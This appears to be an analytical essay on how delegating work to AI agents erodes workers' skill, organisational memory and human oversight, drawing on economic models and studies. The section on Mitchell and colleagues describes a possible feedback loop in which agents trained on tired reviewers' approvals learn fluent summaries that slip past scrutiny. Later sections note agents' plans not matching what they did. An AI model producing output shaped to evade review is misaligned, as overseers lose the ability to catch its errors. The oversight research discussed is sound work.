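Randomised trials can separate the effect of AI from changes in the patients or the workload. In one by Bastani and colleagues, some students practised with AI before they had to work without it. Those given ordinary AI help did worse once it was gone than students who had practised without AI, but a version designed as a tutor avoided this loss.

Programmers also lost skill by delegating to AI in a study by Shen and Tamkin, cited in *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), though they lost less if they stayed mentally engaged with the work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) similarly concludes from research on programmers and students that those who delegated everything lost conceptual understanding, while some ways of working with AI preserved learning.

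These results concern people who are learning, so they are better evidence about a new clerk than about one with twenty years in accounts payable. They fit the customer-support study, in which workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely were still faster during outages. Those workers got practice from reading each suggestion and deciding whether to send it, much more than a person gets from approving an agent's finished work in batches.

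The evidence on how delegation affects experienced office workers' skills is mostly indirect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers who reported on 936 real uses of generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they did. A survey cannot show that their ability declined, since people may sensibly think less about a task that the AI does well.

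The same review gives the best reason to doubt that relying on a tool always weakens people's skills. Calculators took over a skill that schools had drilled for generations, yet two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using them improved students' calculation and problem-solving. But those students were still learning mathematics and had to decide what to calculate, whereas at AccComp the software took over that decision too.

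### Caosun and Aral's model

The evidence so far leaves a puzzle about incentives. If delegation costs a firm skill that it needs, its managers should see this coming and delegate less. Caosun and Aral built a mathematical model of one worker to show why they might not. The worker's output p and skill S follow two equations:

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

Here u is the intensity of AI use, from 0 (none) to 1 (full automation). The tool's contribution has a part α that is the same for everyone and a part βS that grows with the worker's skill S. γ makes further use less and less productive. S̄ is the skill the worker would reach with full practice, and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting.

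In the first equation, a worker with skill S who uses AI at intensity u produces (1 − u)S by hand and the rest with the tool. In the second, her skill drifts towards S̄(1 − u), where S̄ is her potential skill, so at an intensity of 0.6 she ends up with 40 per cent of her potential skill.

Suppose S̄ = 1, u = 0.6, α = 1, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.3. A fully practised worker produces 1 without AI. When she adopts the tool, her output rises to

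0.4 × 1 + (1 + 0.4 − 0.18) × 0.6 = 1.13

Her skill then starts to fall. With κ = 0.3 per year, a value Caosun and Aral often use, the next years look like this:

| Years since adoption | Skill | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Output drops below its old level after about 17 months, but a manager who leaves after two years can still report almost 4 per cent more total output than the worker would have produced alone. That gain is gone by the end of the third year, and every later year adds to the loss.

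The decline in skill can also lead a manager to think that using more AI would solve the problem. Once skill has fallen to 0.4, handing the whole job to the tool would immediately raise output from 0.75 to 0.86. But the worker would then get no practice, so their skill would fall towards zero and output would settle at 0.70.

This illustration fixes the level of use, but in the full model someone chooses it. Caosun and Aral find that even a decision-maker who foresees the whole decline may adopt the tool if he values the early gains more than the later losses. The outcome is worse for the worker when a manager with a shorter horizon decides. In one of their examples, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. They call it an "augmentation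 trap" when the manager's choice leaves the worker worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without AI.

In a related model, *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) assumes that people choose what suits them now and ignore the future. A more proficient AI can then leave them less productive in the long run.

Ordinary productivity figures would not show any of this in the first year. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) summarises a model by Bondi and Johnson (2026) in which standard measures may overstate the lasting benefit of AI because they miss changes in workers' skill.

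### What would reverse the loss

When S̄ is 1 and skill has settled, the model gives an output of

1 + (α + β − 2)u + (1 − β − γ)u²

With the numbers above, this is 1 − 0.6u + 0.3u², which is below 1 at every level of use. Using the tool less would therefore reduce the loss but not produce a gain. The table shows the long-run effect of changing one parameter at a time.

| Change | Long-run result |
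|---|---|
| α rises from 1 to more than 1.42 | Output exceeds unaided work |
| β rises from 0.4 to more than 1.45 | Output exceeds unaided work |
| S̄ falls from 1 to less than 0.66 | Output exceeds what this worker could do alone |
| γ falls from 0.3 to 0 | Output is still lower, at 0.86 |
| u falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | Output is still lower, at 0.89 |
| κ changes | The same loss comes sooner or later |

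A higher α means that the AI does more by itself, and agents are moving quickly in that direction. A firm that would lose from delegation with this year's agent might gain with next year's, even though its staff forget just as much. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model by letting the tool's coverage grow, partly because experienced staff teach it as they use it.

A firm can raise β by arranging the work so that good results depend on the worker's judgement. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, junior lawyers draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version. This reduces output somewhat at first, which a manager with quarterly targets will notice. The benefit may also fade, because people tend to question a system's output less as they get used to it.

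The value of κ matters more when somebody chooses the level of use. If skill recovers quickly, giving up practice means forgoing more skill, so a far-sighted manager uses the tool less. κ also determines how long relearning takes. At κ = 0.3, a worker who goes back to unaided practice closes half the gap to full skill in 2.3 years. AccComp's accountants were improving noticeably after about two years, which is compatible with that figure, but nobody measured how much skill they had regained.

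When β is below 1, a team in the model can also split into two groups. Beginners gain most from the tool, so they use it most and lose what skill they have, while experts hardly use it and keep improving. As a result, fewer beginners may become experts.

Caosun and Aral have not fitted the model to data, and a firm cannot observe α or β directly. Their examples are only illustrations. They list experienced doctors' use of diagnostic AI among the uses that leave people better off, but the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that.

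The model's most important assumption is that using AI always reduces skill. If the tool teaches, as the tutoring version did for students, the second equation is wrong and output may keep rising. The model also leaves out AI failures, which *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) includes. In that paper's model, a worker is slower than the AI whenever the AI is functioning, but the firm may still give her some of the work because it will need her skill if the AI fails.

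### Obsolete skills and skills still needed

People have always given up skills to tools, usually without regret. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention cursive handwriting, which gave way to the computer keyboard, and changing gears by hand, which gave way to the automatic gearbox. Keeping up a useless skill takes time that people could spend learning a new one. A fall in unaided performance is therefore an argument against delegation only if somebody will need the skill.

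AccComp may not have needed its accountants to calculate depreciation. If the firm had kept the software, the tax reports would presumably have stayed correct. A manager there said profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go". The firm later tried to add some automation to the new system.

But the accountants remained legally responsible for reports they no longer understood. The firm had also come to depend on the software company, which gave that company more bargaining power. AccComp's senior managers decided to withdraw the software without knowing what it did, which suggests that a firm can need a skill even to make sensible decisions about its tools.

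Even so, part of the skill was obsolete. No client benefits when an accountant does the arithmetic by hand. The accountants needed to know that the differences in depreciation must be allocated, and to recognise a figure that could not be right. In accounts payable, the firm can do without the skill of typing in account codes, but it may need people who know when a supplier's extra pallets are legitimate, as long as the agent can be wrong about them.

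Practising the routine part may maintain workers' judgement, so a firm cannot assume that workers who lose the routine skill will keep their judgement. Caosun and Aral recommend regular assessments without AI, in which workers also explain their reasoning. A firm could give its clerks a sample of old invoices, some with serious errors, and count how many of the errors they catch. If the clerks have become slow but still catch the serious errors, the loss is probably harmless.

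Firms are already deciding which skills they can do without. *Skill Deprioritization* (Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared job advertisements from 1,820 listed American companies before and after the release of ChatGPT. At the companies most exposed to generative AI, demand fell by 21.3 per cent for coordination skills and by 23 per cent for skills in dividing up tasks, relative to the other companies. Demand for skills in assigning work to people and resolving conflicts did not change significantly.

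Job advertisements show whom a firm wants to hire, but its current staff may be as skilled as ever. The changes in them also came so soon after ChatGPT's release that they reflect managers' expectations of AI more than its results. Treating coordination as a dispensable skill on that basis is risky, because tests of agents on company work have barely measured how well agents fit their work around other people's.

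## How firms forget, and whether they keep producing experts

A clerk who forgets how to settle a disputed invoice can usually ask a colleague. The firm has forgotten only when no colleague knows either and no file or program can replace that knowledge. Evidence about individual skill is therefore not enough to show what happens to the firm, which also loses knowledge when people leave and gains it when newcomers learn.

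### Where a firm keeps its knowledge

In 1991 the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson listed the places where an organisation stores its past. Five are inside it:

- individuals, who remember what they have seen and done
- culture, the shared language and stories that newcomers pick up
- transformations, the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, such as the steps from invoice to payment
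- structures, the roles that settle who decides what
- ecology, the physical layout of the workplace

They also counted external archives, such as former employees and auditors, who may remember things about the firm that it no longer knows.

An invoice agent affects several of these places. Its skill files and weights become part of the procedure, and the clerk's role shrinks to approval. If the AI supplier keeps the logs, some of the firm's memory moves to an external archive.

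Skill erosion affects only individuals. If one clerk loses her skill while three colleagues keep theirs, the firm has forgotten nothing. A firm can also forget when a clerk resigns, even though she keeps her skill. Benkard notes in *Learning and Forgetting* that an organisation can forget even if "no individual is forgetting anything".

### How fast experience fades

Economists usually describe organisational forgetting with one equation:

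K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K is the firm's stock of experience in month t, counted in units of output such as ships. q is the month's output, and λ is the share of earlier experience that the firm retains from one month to the next. If λ is 1, a ship built ten years ago counts as much towards the stock as one built last month. If production stops, q is zero, and λ¹² of the stock remains after a year. Researchers can't observe K directly, so they look for the value of λ that best explains the labour hours each ship or plane took.

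The best-known estimates of how fast firms forget concern Liberty ships, the standardised cargo vessels that American yards built during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their experience each month, according to a passage by César Hidalgo in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used records from the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building, because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar design needs more hours per ship, which can look like forgetting. The resulting rates of forgetting were much lower and, in Thompson's words, "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts them at 3 to 6 per cent a month.

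Benkard studied the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about a sixth of the labour that the first had, but the labour needed per plane then rose again. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Lockheed laid workers off when orders fell and often could not get the same people back. A union agreement let senior workers claim vacant jobs and displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so filling one vacancy could change who held as many as ten positions. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained 96 per cent of its experience from month to month.

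| Estimate | Lost each month | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships, as Hidalgo reports it | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Thompson, if the true rate is zero | 0% | 100% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% |

In Benkard's model, the hours needed per plane are proportional to K^−0.63, where K is the firm's accumulated experience. A year's pause would reduce K to 0.613 of its earlier level, which would raise the hours per plane by about 36 per cent (0.613^−0.63 ≈ 1.36). That increase is costly, but the firm would still need far fewer hours than if it were starting again.

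Experience also carried over only partly to similar work. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the plane, about 70 per cent of its experience with the older versions applied, even though the same plants built both. Settling invoices and supervising an invoice agent are less alike than building the two versions of the plane, so supervision may be a poor substitute for practice.

Even Benkard's moderate figure has critics. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. Strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spares explained the rise in costs on that company's MD-80. When the researchers allowed for strikes and shortages at Lockheed, they also found less forgetting there, though they had to use a stand-in measure of shortages.

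Their evidence on strikes is more useful for understanding delegation. At both companies, costs rose a little around each strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had replaced the strikers on the line, and the researchers argue that a firm forgets less if its managers know the production work. Managers who have only ever watched agents do the work would not have that knowledge.

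### What leaves with people

None of these studies could separate fading skill from staff turnover, because they had data on factories and not on workers. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* isolated individual forgetting in a laboratory. Paid subjects spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical device, then returned up to 114 days later. How much speed they lost depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away.

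David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, measured how much turnover and skill decay each contributed to forgetting in the same firms. They followed individual paramedics through ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Turnover contributed twice as much as skill decay.

Their framework shows what a remedy would have to change. Let λ now be the share of experience that staff who stay retain, and γ the share of leavers' experience that the firm retains. If a newcomer's recent experience is worth as much as a veteran's, turnover accounts for this share of the forgetting:

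(λ − γ) / (1 − γ)

With invented values of 0.9 for λ and 0.7 for γ, the share is two thirds, which matches their finding. If a firm kept everything useful from the experience of employees who leave, γ would rise to λ and the turnover part would disappear.

Losing experienced staff may hurt ambulance firms more than offices. Ambulance firms must send the nearest crew, so they cannot match the hardest calls to their most experienced people. An office that has lost staff can still give a difficult invoice to the one buyer who knows the supplier.

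Written procedures seem to limit the damage from turnover, at least in repetitive work. In a laboratory experiment by Rao and Argote (2006), turnover did less harm to groups whose members had specialised roles and set procedures. Ton and Huckman (2008) studied four years of data from an American retail chain and found that turnover hurt performance in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from standard procedure, but not in stores that followed it closely.

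Procedures can also leave out something that nobody knew was important, as happened with Fogbank, a classified material used in American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it around the end of the 1980s and later needed more to refurbish old warheads. By then, according to a 2009 Government Accountability Office report, almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left, and the government had kept few records of the process.

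Engineers built a new plant, but the first Fogbank they made there was not right. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed from a raw material. The old specification set a maximum for the impurity but no minimum, because the original workers had not known that the product needed it. They had made good Fogbank because the raw material contained the impurity, so the process depended partly on something nobody knew about. Interviewing all of them before they retired might not have revealed the impurity's role, but detailed measurements of every batch might have.

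### A year after the agent takes over

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how delegation would affect experience. Suppose staff settle 1,000 mismatched invoices a month and λ is 0.96, as at Lockheed. Their experience levels off at 25,000 invoices, where the 4 per cent lost each month equals the 1,000 gained. If an agent then takes nine in ten invoices, staff experience falls gradually towards 2,500. After one year, 65 per cent of the original level is left, and after three years, 31 per cent.

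Nobody has measured λ for invoice work, and Thompson's value of zero would mean that no knowledge is lost. The equation also treats every invoice as equally instructive. If the agent handles the easy invoices and leaves the disputed ones to experienced staff, they may keep most of the knowledge that matters.

As at AccComp, good results can hide the loss. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, a synthesis of existing research with no new data, calls this capability masking: managers see plausible output, conclude that AI has replaced the ability behind it, and hire fewer people. A clerk with twenty years' experience can rely on past practice for a while, but a newcomer who handles only the disputes has none to rely on.

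### Catrinescu's two generations

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model of one worker to a firm with juniors and seniors. Before AI, juniors do the work that others have written down or can easily teach, and seniors do the work that needs judgement. AI gradually learns to do more of the judgement work, and where it learns this depends on the kind of work.

Some judgement is common to many firms, such as how to spot a risky clause in a contract. AI suppliers learn it from the whole market, whatever one firm does. Other judgement concerns the firm's own clients, its old computer systems or the reasons for a decision it took in 2019. AI can learn this only from the firm's own seniors, as they work through the system and the firm keeps their corrections. In simplified notation:

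dG/dt = a(1 − G) − rG

dF/dt = bH(1 − F) − rF

G and F are the shares of general and firm-specific work that AI covers. Suppliers learn at rate a, and the firm captures its seniors' judgement at rate b. H is the amount of skilled senior work done through AI. Changes in the work make old knowledge useless at rate r.

With a = 0.10 and r = 0.03 a year, G settles at 0.10/0.13, or 77 per cent. If the firm captures nothing, b is zero and F shrinks by about 3 per cent a year. The supplier's product keeps improving, but its coverage of what is specific to the firm goes out of date.

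In the model, juniors become seniors only by practising without AI on work that AI does not cover. The rate at which new seniors form therefore depends on the number of juniors, the share of work they do unaided and the share of the firm's work that AI leaves uncovered. Compared with November 2022, the main scenario gives for 2035:

0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87 ≈ 0.36

The firm has nearly as many juniors as before, but it produces seniors at about a third of the old rate. Most of the drop comes from delegation. If juniors never used AI, the firm would produce seniors at 98% of the old rate.

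The table compares three policies. In the main scenario, the firm captures none of its seniors' judgement. Under the apprenticeship policy, the firm also captures none, but juniors do a fifth of the uncovered work without AI.

| | Main scenario | Firm captures judgement | Apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors' share of staff in 2035 (58% in 2022) | 66% | 75% | 72% |
| Rate of forming seniors in 2035 (2022 = 1) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
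| Wage bill in 2035, compared with 2022 | −21% | −21% | −23% |
| Output lost in 2035 | 1.5% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Output lost in 2050 | 9.1% | 2.0% | 4.7% |

Demand for juniors falls first, reaching a low in 2027, because AI helps most with the work they do. Their share of the staff then rises because a junior with AI can do more of the work that once needed a senior. In the main scenario, the firm has too few seniors from 2032 onward.

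A manager who looks ahead three years sees the saving in wages and almost none of the loss. Apprenticeship reduces the later loss but lowers output from the start, so such a manager is unlikely to choose it. Capturing seniors' judgement yields more output through 2050 but trains the fewest seniors. The danger appears when the work changes suddenly. Catrinescu simulates a shock in 2040 that cuts AI's coverage by 25 percentage points. Twelve years later, the capturing firm has recovered 15 of the 25 points on its firm-specific work, while the firm in the main scenario has recovered none.

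Catrinescu had to assume the rates a and b, which no published data measure, as well as the share of work that is specific to the firm (40 per cent) and the level of skill that makes someone a senior. The low point in 2027 follows from the model's assumed adoption curve. If suppliers learn twice as fast, output lost in 2035 falls from 1.5 to 0.2 per cent. If agents are assumed to take on more of each job, juniors in the model stop practising altogether and the loss reaches 26 per cent by 2050. Both changes are plausible descriptions of 2026.

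The assumption that only unaided practice produces experts matters even more. A junior who works through an agent and has to deal with its mistakes may learn where the agent fails, which could be what a senior needs to know in 2040. Catrinescu calls this the sharpest question the paper leaves open. The answer may depend on who bears the consequences. If a senior signs off every payment, the senior hears about the overpayment, and the junior who worked with the agent may learn nothing from it.

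A related doubt is whether AI suppliers will still have people to learn from. New questions on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers helped one another, fell from over 200,000 a month in 2014 to about 1,400 in July 2026. Catrinescu takes this as a sign that AI can dry up its own source of training material. But the decline began before language models, and the models have kept getting better at programming as the number of questions fell. Suppliers can pay experts for examples, and in programming a model can practise against tests, but neither method teaches a model about one firm's clients.

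### Fewer young workers on the payroll

If firms are already training fewer experts, the change should appear first in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), whose results Catrinescu relies on, examined American payroll records from November 2022 to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 per cent in the least exposed. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier.

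Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The decline among young workers is concentrated where AI automates tasks, and it comes from reduced hiring, with little difference in pay. Advertisements on the recruitment site Indeed show a similar pattern, with entry-level postings 7.5 per cent lower in May 2026 than a year earlier and senior postings 14.7 per cent higher.

Catrinescu reports that official bodies explain young people's difficulties differently. The European Central Bank attributes the weakness in the euro area to a cooling economy. The OECD thinks language models play a limited role, and the International Labour Organization estimates that only 6.1 per cent of young workers are in occupations highly susceptible to disruption by AI.

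A general slowdown explains the payroll gap poorly, because it should also hurt young people in occupations with little exposure to AI, where their employment grew. A slump concentrated in software and other office work fits better, since those jobs are also the most exposed. Such a slump would have to spare experienced staff in the same jobs, but it could for a while, because employers often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The evidence therefore favours some effect of AI on young workers but doesn't establish its size.

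It is weaker evidence on whether firms will run out of experts. A firm that hires fewer juniors may train them better, and it can hire people who learned general skills elsewhere, though it will find it harder to hire people who already know its suppliers. IBM has announced that it will triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future seniors, so some employers already see the problem. Catrinescu proposes a more direct check: whether the tasks listed in entry-level advertisements have become harder since 2023. The tasks should be harder if juniors now have to start on work that AI cannot do.

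### Agents that do not resign

Most of this evidence concerns what firms lose when people stop practising. But if David and Brachet's result holds beyond ambulance crews, firms lose more through turnover, and AI agents could be the best remedy yet. An agent does not retire or leave for a competitor. It can also record every file it opens, every message it sends and every correction it receives, whereas a departing buyer might leave a few pages of notes and offer to answer questions.

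Agents can also collect knowledge from people long before they leave. *Hivemind* proposes that AI assistants record decisions, the reasons behind them and lessons from failures as people work, so that nobody has to write them up. A colleague's agent could then request that knowledge, even if the colleague had never met the person it came from. The note about full pallets would still be available after the buyer who made the agreement and his successor had both left.

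The best experimental support comes from teams made up entirely of AI agents. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build software together and propose rules when they repeatedly interfered with one another's work. One rule required a reviewer to check any change to an interface, the part of a program that other parts rely on. The rule applied to the role, so a new reviewer had the same duty as the previous one.

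The researchers then gave a new project to new agents that had no access to their predecessors' private memories or code. The new agents worked with no inherited rules, with the rules as text, or with the same text plus software that applied the rules automatically. Each condition had 30 runs.

| What the new team inherited | Correct behaviour of the software |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| Rules as readable text | 34.6% |
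| Rules as text, applied by software | 41.2% |

A team of agents can thus benefit from the experience of members it never worked with, and it benefits more when the rules are built into the work. This resembles the evidence that turnover among people does less harm where they follow set procedures. The inherited rules raised γ in David and Brachet's equation.

The rules covered only part of what a team needs to know. Of the rules that came into sustained use, 87 per cent dealt with reviewing and merging code, preparing releases or managing evidence that the software worked. In the main experiment, teams that could make such rules used about 70 per cent more tokens than similar teams that could not. Because every team member was an AI agent, the results do not show whether a firm's people would gain or lose knowledge.

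Firms also have to keep the records, and many apparently don't. Catrinescu reports seeing only deployments that discarded experts' corrections by default. Logs also begin when the firm deploys the agent, so they contain nothing earlier unless someone adds it. A firm with high turnover and good logs could well retain more knowledge after delegation than before. Logs offer less to a firm whose clerks have been there for decades, and those clerks have more skill to lose if they stop practising.

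### Records that nobody can interpret

Organisational memory is knowledge from the past that still shapes what a firm does, so ten thousand tickets on a forgotten server do not count, however complete they are. They could count again if the firm gave them to a current AI agent, which can read them all and pick out the precedents for a new dispute. Most archives used to be too long for anyone to search properly.

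So a trained model can be part of a firm's memory even if nobody understands its weights. If the model delays every payment to one supplier by a week, as the firm's clerks did after an old fraud, that fraud is still affecting what the firm does. AccComp's depreciation software was memory in the same sense, and the firm forgot part of the task when it switched the software off.

Two checks distinguish these kinds of memory. The first is whether a person or an agent that never worked with the people who made the record can handle an old case as the firm would, using only the record. The second is whether anyone can work out that the answer should change when one fact that mattered is changed. Fogbank's surviving records failed the first check. The model that delays payments passes the first but would probably fail the second.

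Process atoms might pass the second check, since each one includes the reason for its rule. But Kirchdorfer and colleagues leave open how human experts in a large company could keep a growing store of atoms accurate, and who would be responsible for it. Those experts would need to know the work themselves.

The AI system may also supply the recorded reasons itself. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes voice-based AI that words and arranges the record of a medical consultation, which the doctor approves afterwards. An invoice agent could likewise write "price difference accepted under supplier agreement" when it had only found a similar case. A clerk who knows the supplier would question that, but after she leaves, readers would take it for the firm's own reason.

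Firms also need to forget some things on purpose. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* argues that companies should decide which knowledge to keep and which to discard. The week's delay is an obvious rule to discard if the fraud can no longer happen. But managers can't decide to drop a rule if nobody in the firm knows the model follows it.

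## Whether people can oversee work they no longer do

If nobody in a firm knows that a model delays payments to one supplier, nobody will ask whether it should. Oversight depends partly on knowing such details, and people tend to lose that knowledge once they stop doing the work. Other parts of oversight may not depend on having done the work.

### A wrong total and a broken promise

Suppose an agent pays a manufacturer's bills and makes price offers to its customers. It approves an invoice whose lines add up to EUR 9,400 but whose stated total is EUR 9,700. It also offers a new customer a discount of 12 per cent, which is within the firm's written limit of 15 per cent. But three years ago the sales director made an unwritten promise to the firm's oldest distributor that nobody else in the region would get more than 10 per cent.

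To deal with either error, somebody has to notice that something may be wrong, know what would be right in this firm, have the authority and time to step in, and know what to do next.

A person needs no experience of accounts to notice the wrong total, and a simple program will detect it more reliably than a clerk. Only someone who knows the firm's history would see a problem with the discount, because every field is correct, the new customer is pleased, and the distributor has not heard about it yet.

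Past work matters most for knowing what would be right. The sales director could have mentioned the promise in one sentence, but people mostly pick up such facts on the job. A salesperson who has dealt with distributors is also more likely to ask whether one of them has a special arrangement. Someone who only approves offers has fewer chances to hear of the promise.

Authority depends much less on experience, because a firm can let someone stop a payment even if she has never made one. It can also give her time, though managers who don't know the job may misjudge how much she needs. A reviewer who has to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

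The wrong total is easy to deal with, because the firm can send it back to the supplier. The discount is harder, because withdrawing the offer would annoy the new customer and honouring it would break the promise. Someone who knows how both companies are likely to react needs to make that choice.

People have long overseen work they could not do themselves. A finance director who has never matched an invoice can run the department well, because her clerks tell her when something looks odd. If an AI agent replaces the clerks, she no longer gets those warnings, even though she still has authority over the work.

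### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The same problem arose in industrial plants and aircraft long before AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable still leave the operators the tasks that nobody could automate. The operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

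Taking over from automation is hard because unused skills decay. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while beginners overshoot and swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, experienced operators may perform like beginners. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is probably already wrong with the plant. Bainbridge added that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

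Watching an automated system is also difficult. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a source for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log may not help, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

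In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote about an "out-of-the-loop performance problem". As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, operators who stop taking part and only receive information lose situation awareness, or their perception and understanding of what is going on. This can happen to people whose skills are intact. A buyer with thirty years' experience may not know how to handle a dispute that an agent has been conducting for two weeks, because he has not followed it. According to Bainbridge, manual operators sometimes came in up to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

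Office work usually allows more time than flying an aircraft. If the buyer can hold the payment until tomorrow, he can read the correspondence first, so losing situation awareness should do less damage in accounts payable than in a cockpit. However, reading the correspondence will not reveal a promise that nobody wrote down.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

In their 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents. Their argument has five main premises:

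1. Agents make mistakes, some of them costly or irreversible. Developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions in advance, and reviewing only the finished output misses some errors, so people have to supervise agents while they work.
2. This supervision takes attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the task and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing.
3. Current agents make it hard. They produce more plans, actions and explanations than a person can read, and they ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.
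4. Extended use of automation weakens the abilities that supervision needs, because people get fewer chances to weigh evidence, question results or do the task themselves.
5. As agents become more capable, the cases that still need a person are rare and difficult, and automation leaves people least prepared for those.

They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on people's reactions, and a tired overseer may approve anything that reads fluently. Training on those approvals could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would weaken oversight further without anybody intending it.

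An office has less need to supervise agents while they work than the argument assumes. A firm can hold the day's payments in a queue and review them before any money leaves, which makes many otherwise irreversible actions reversible. It cannot do this for a price offer that the customer has already read.

The claim that automation weakens the overseer is the most important one, and it has the least direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result a later Norwegian trial did not reproduce, and research on people supervising several unmanned vehicles. They also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these studies measured people supervising AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues report no study that tested how well people caught an agent's errors before and after months of supervising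 it.

The evidence on agents themselves comes from interviews, personal accounts and short experiments. It can show that people supervise agents poorly, but not that supervising made them worse. Nobody has demonstrated the feedback loop either, and Mitchell and colleagues call it only a potential one.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because rapid progress could also remove some of the errors that overseers now have to catch.

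### How people review agents' work

Most of the evidence about agents comes from programming. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers, Microsoft. (Passi is also an author of the position paper, which relies on these interviews.)

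The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks. They put more effort into setting limits, agreeing a plan beforehand and reviewing the code afterwards. The interviews revealed four shortcuts in these reviews:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done
- treating code that passed its tests as correct
- skimming the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd
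- trusting the agent in areas they did not know

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. After reviewing every line, the developer said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." A newcomer who approves an agent's invoices without ever having settled one is in much the same position. Another developer struggled even to change a font size, because they first had to understand code that an agent had written.

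Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, is similarly reassuring. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, it suggests that experienced developers rarely accept whatever an agent writes and prefer to steer the agent and edit its work step by step. Both accounts can be true, because someone can direct an agent closely and still miss a mistake in what it delivers.

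Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how often people miss mistakes, which interviews cannot reveal. They gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with an agent, whose code was either correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

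In separate interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said they examined a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to do a good job. Another said an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". This fits the study's finding that people look closely after something visibly fails.

The wrong total resembles the visible defect. The discount is harder to catch than the silent defect. A participant could have exposed the silent defect with a better test, but no test of the price offer would reveal the sales director's promise.

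The evidence closest to office work concerns agents that operate websites for a user. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises three user studies of these agents from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). People found basic records of the agent's actions cumbersome to check, and an interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Such help could be worse than none, because a confident reviewer has less reason to check again.

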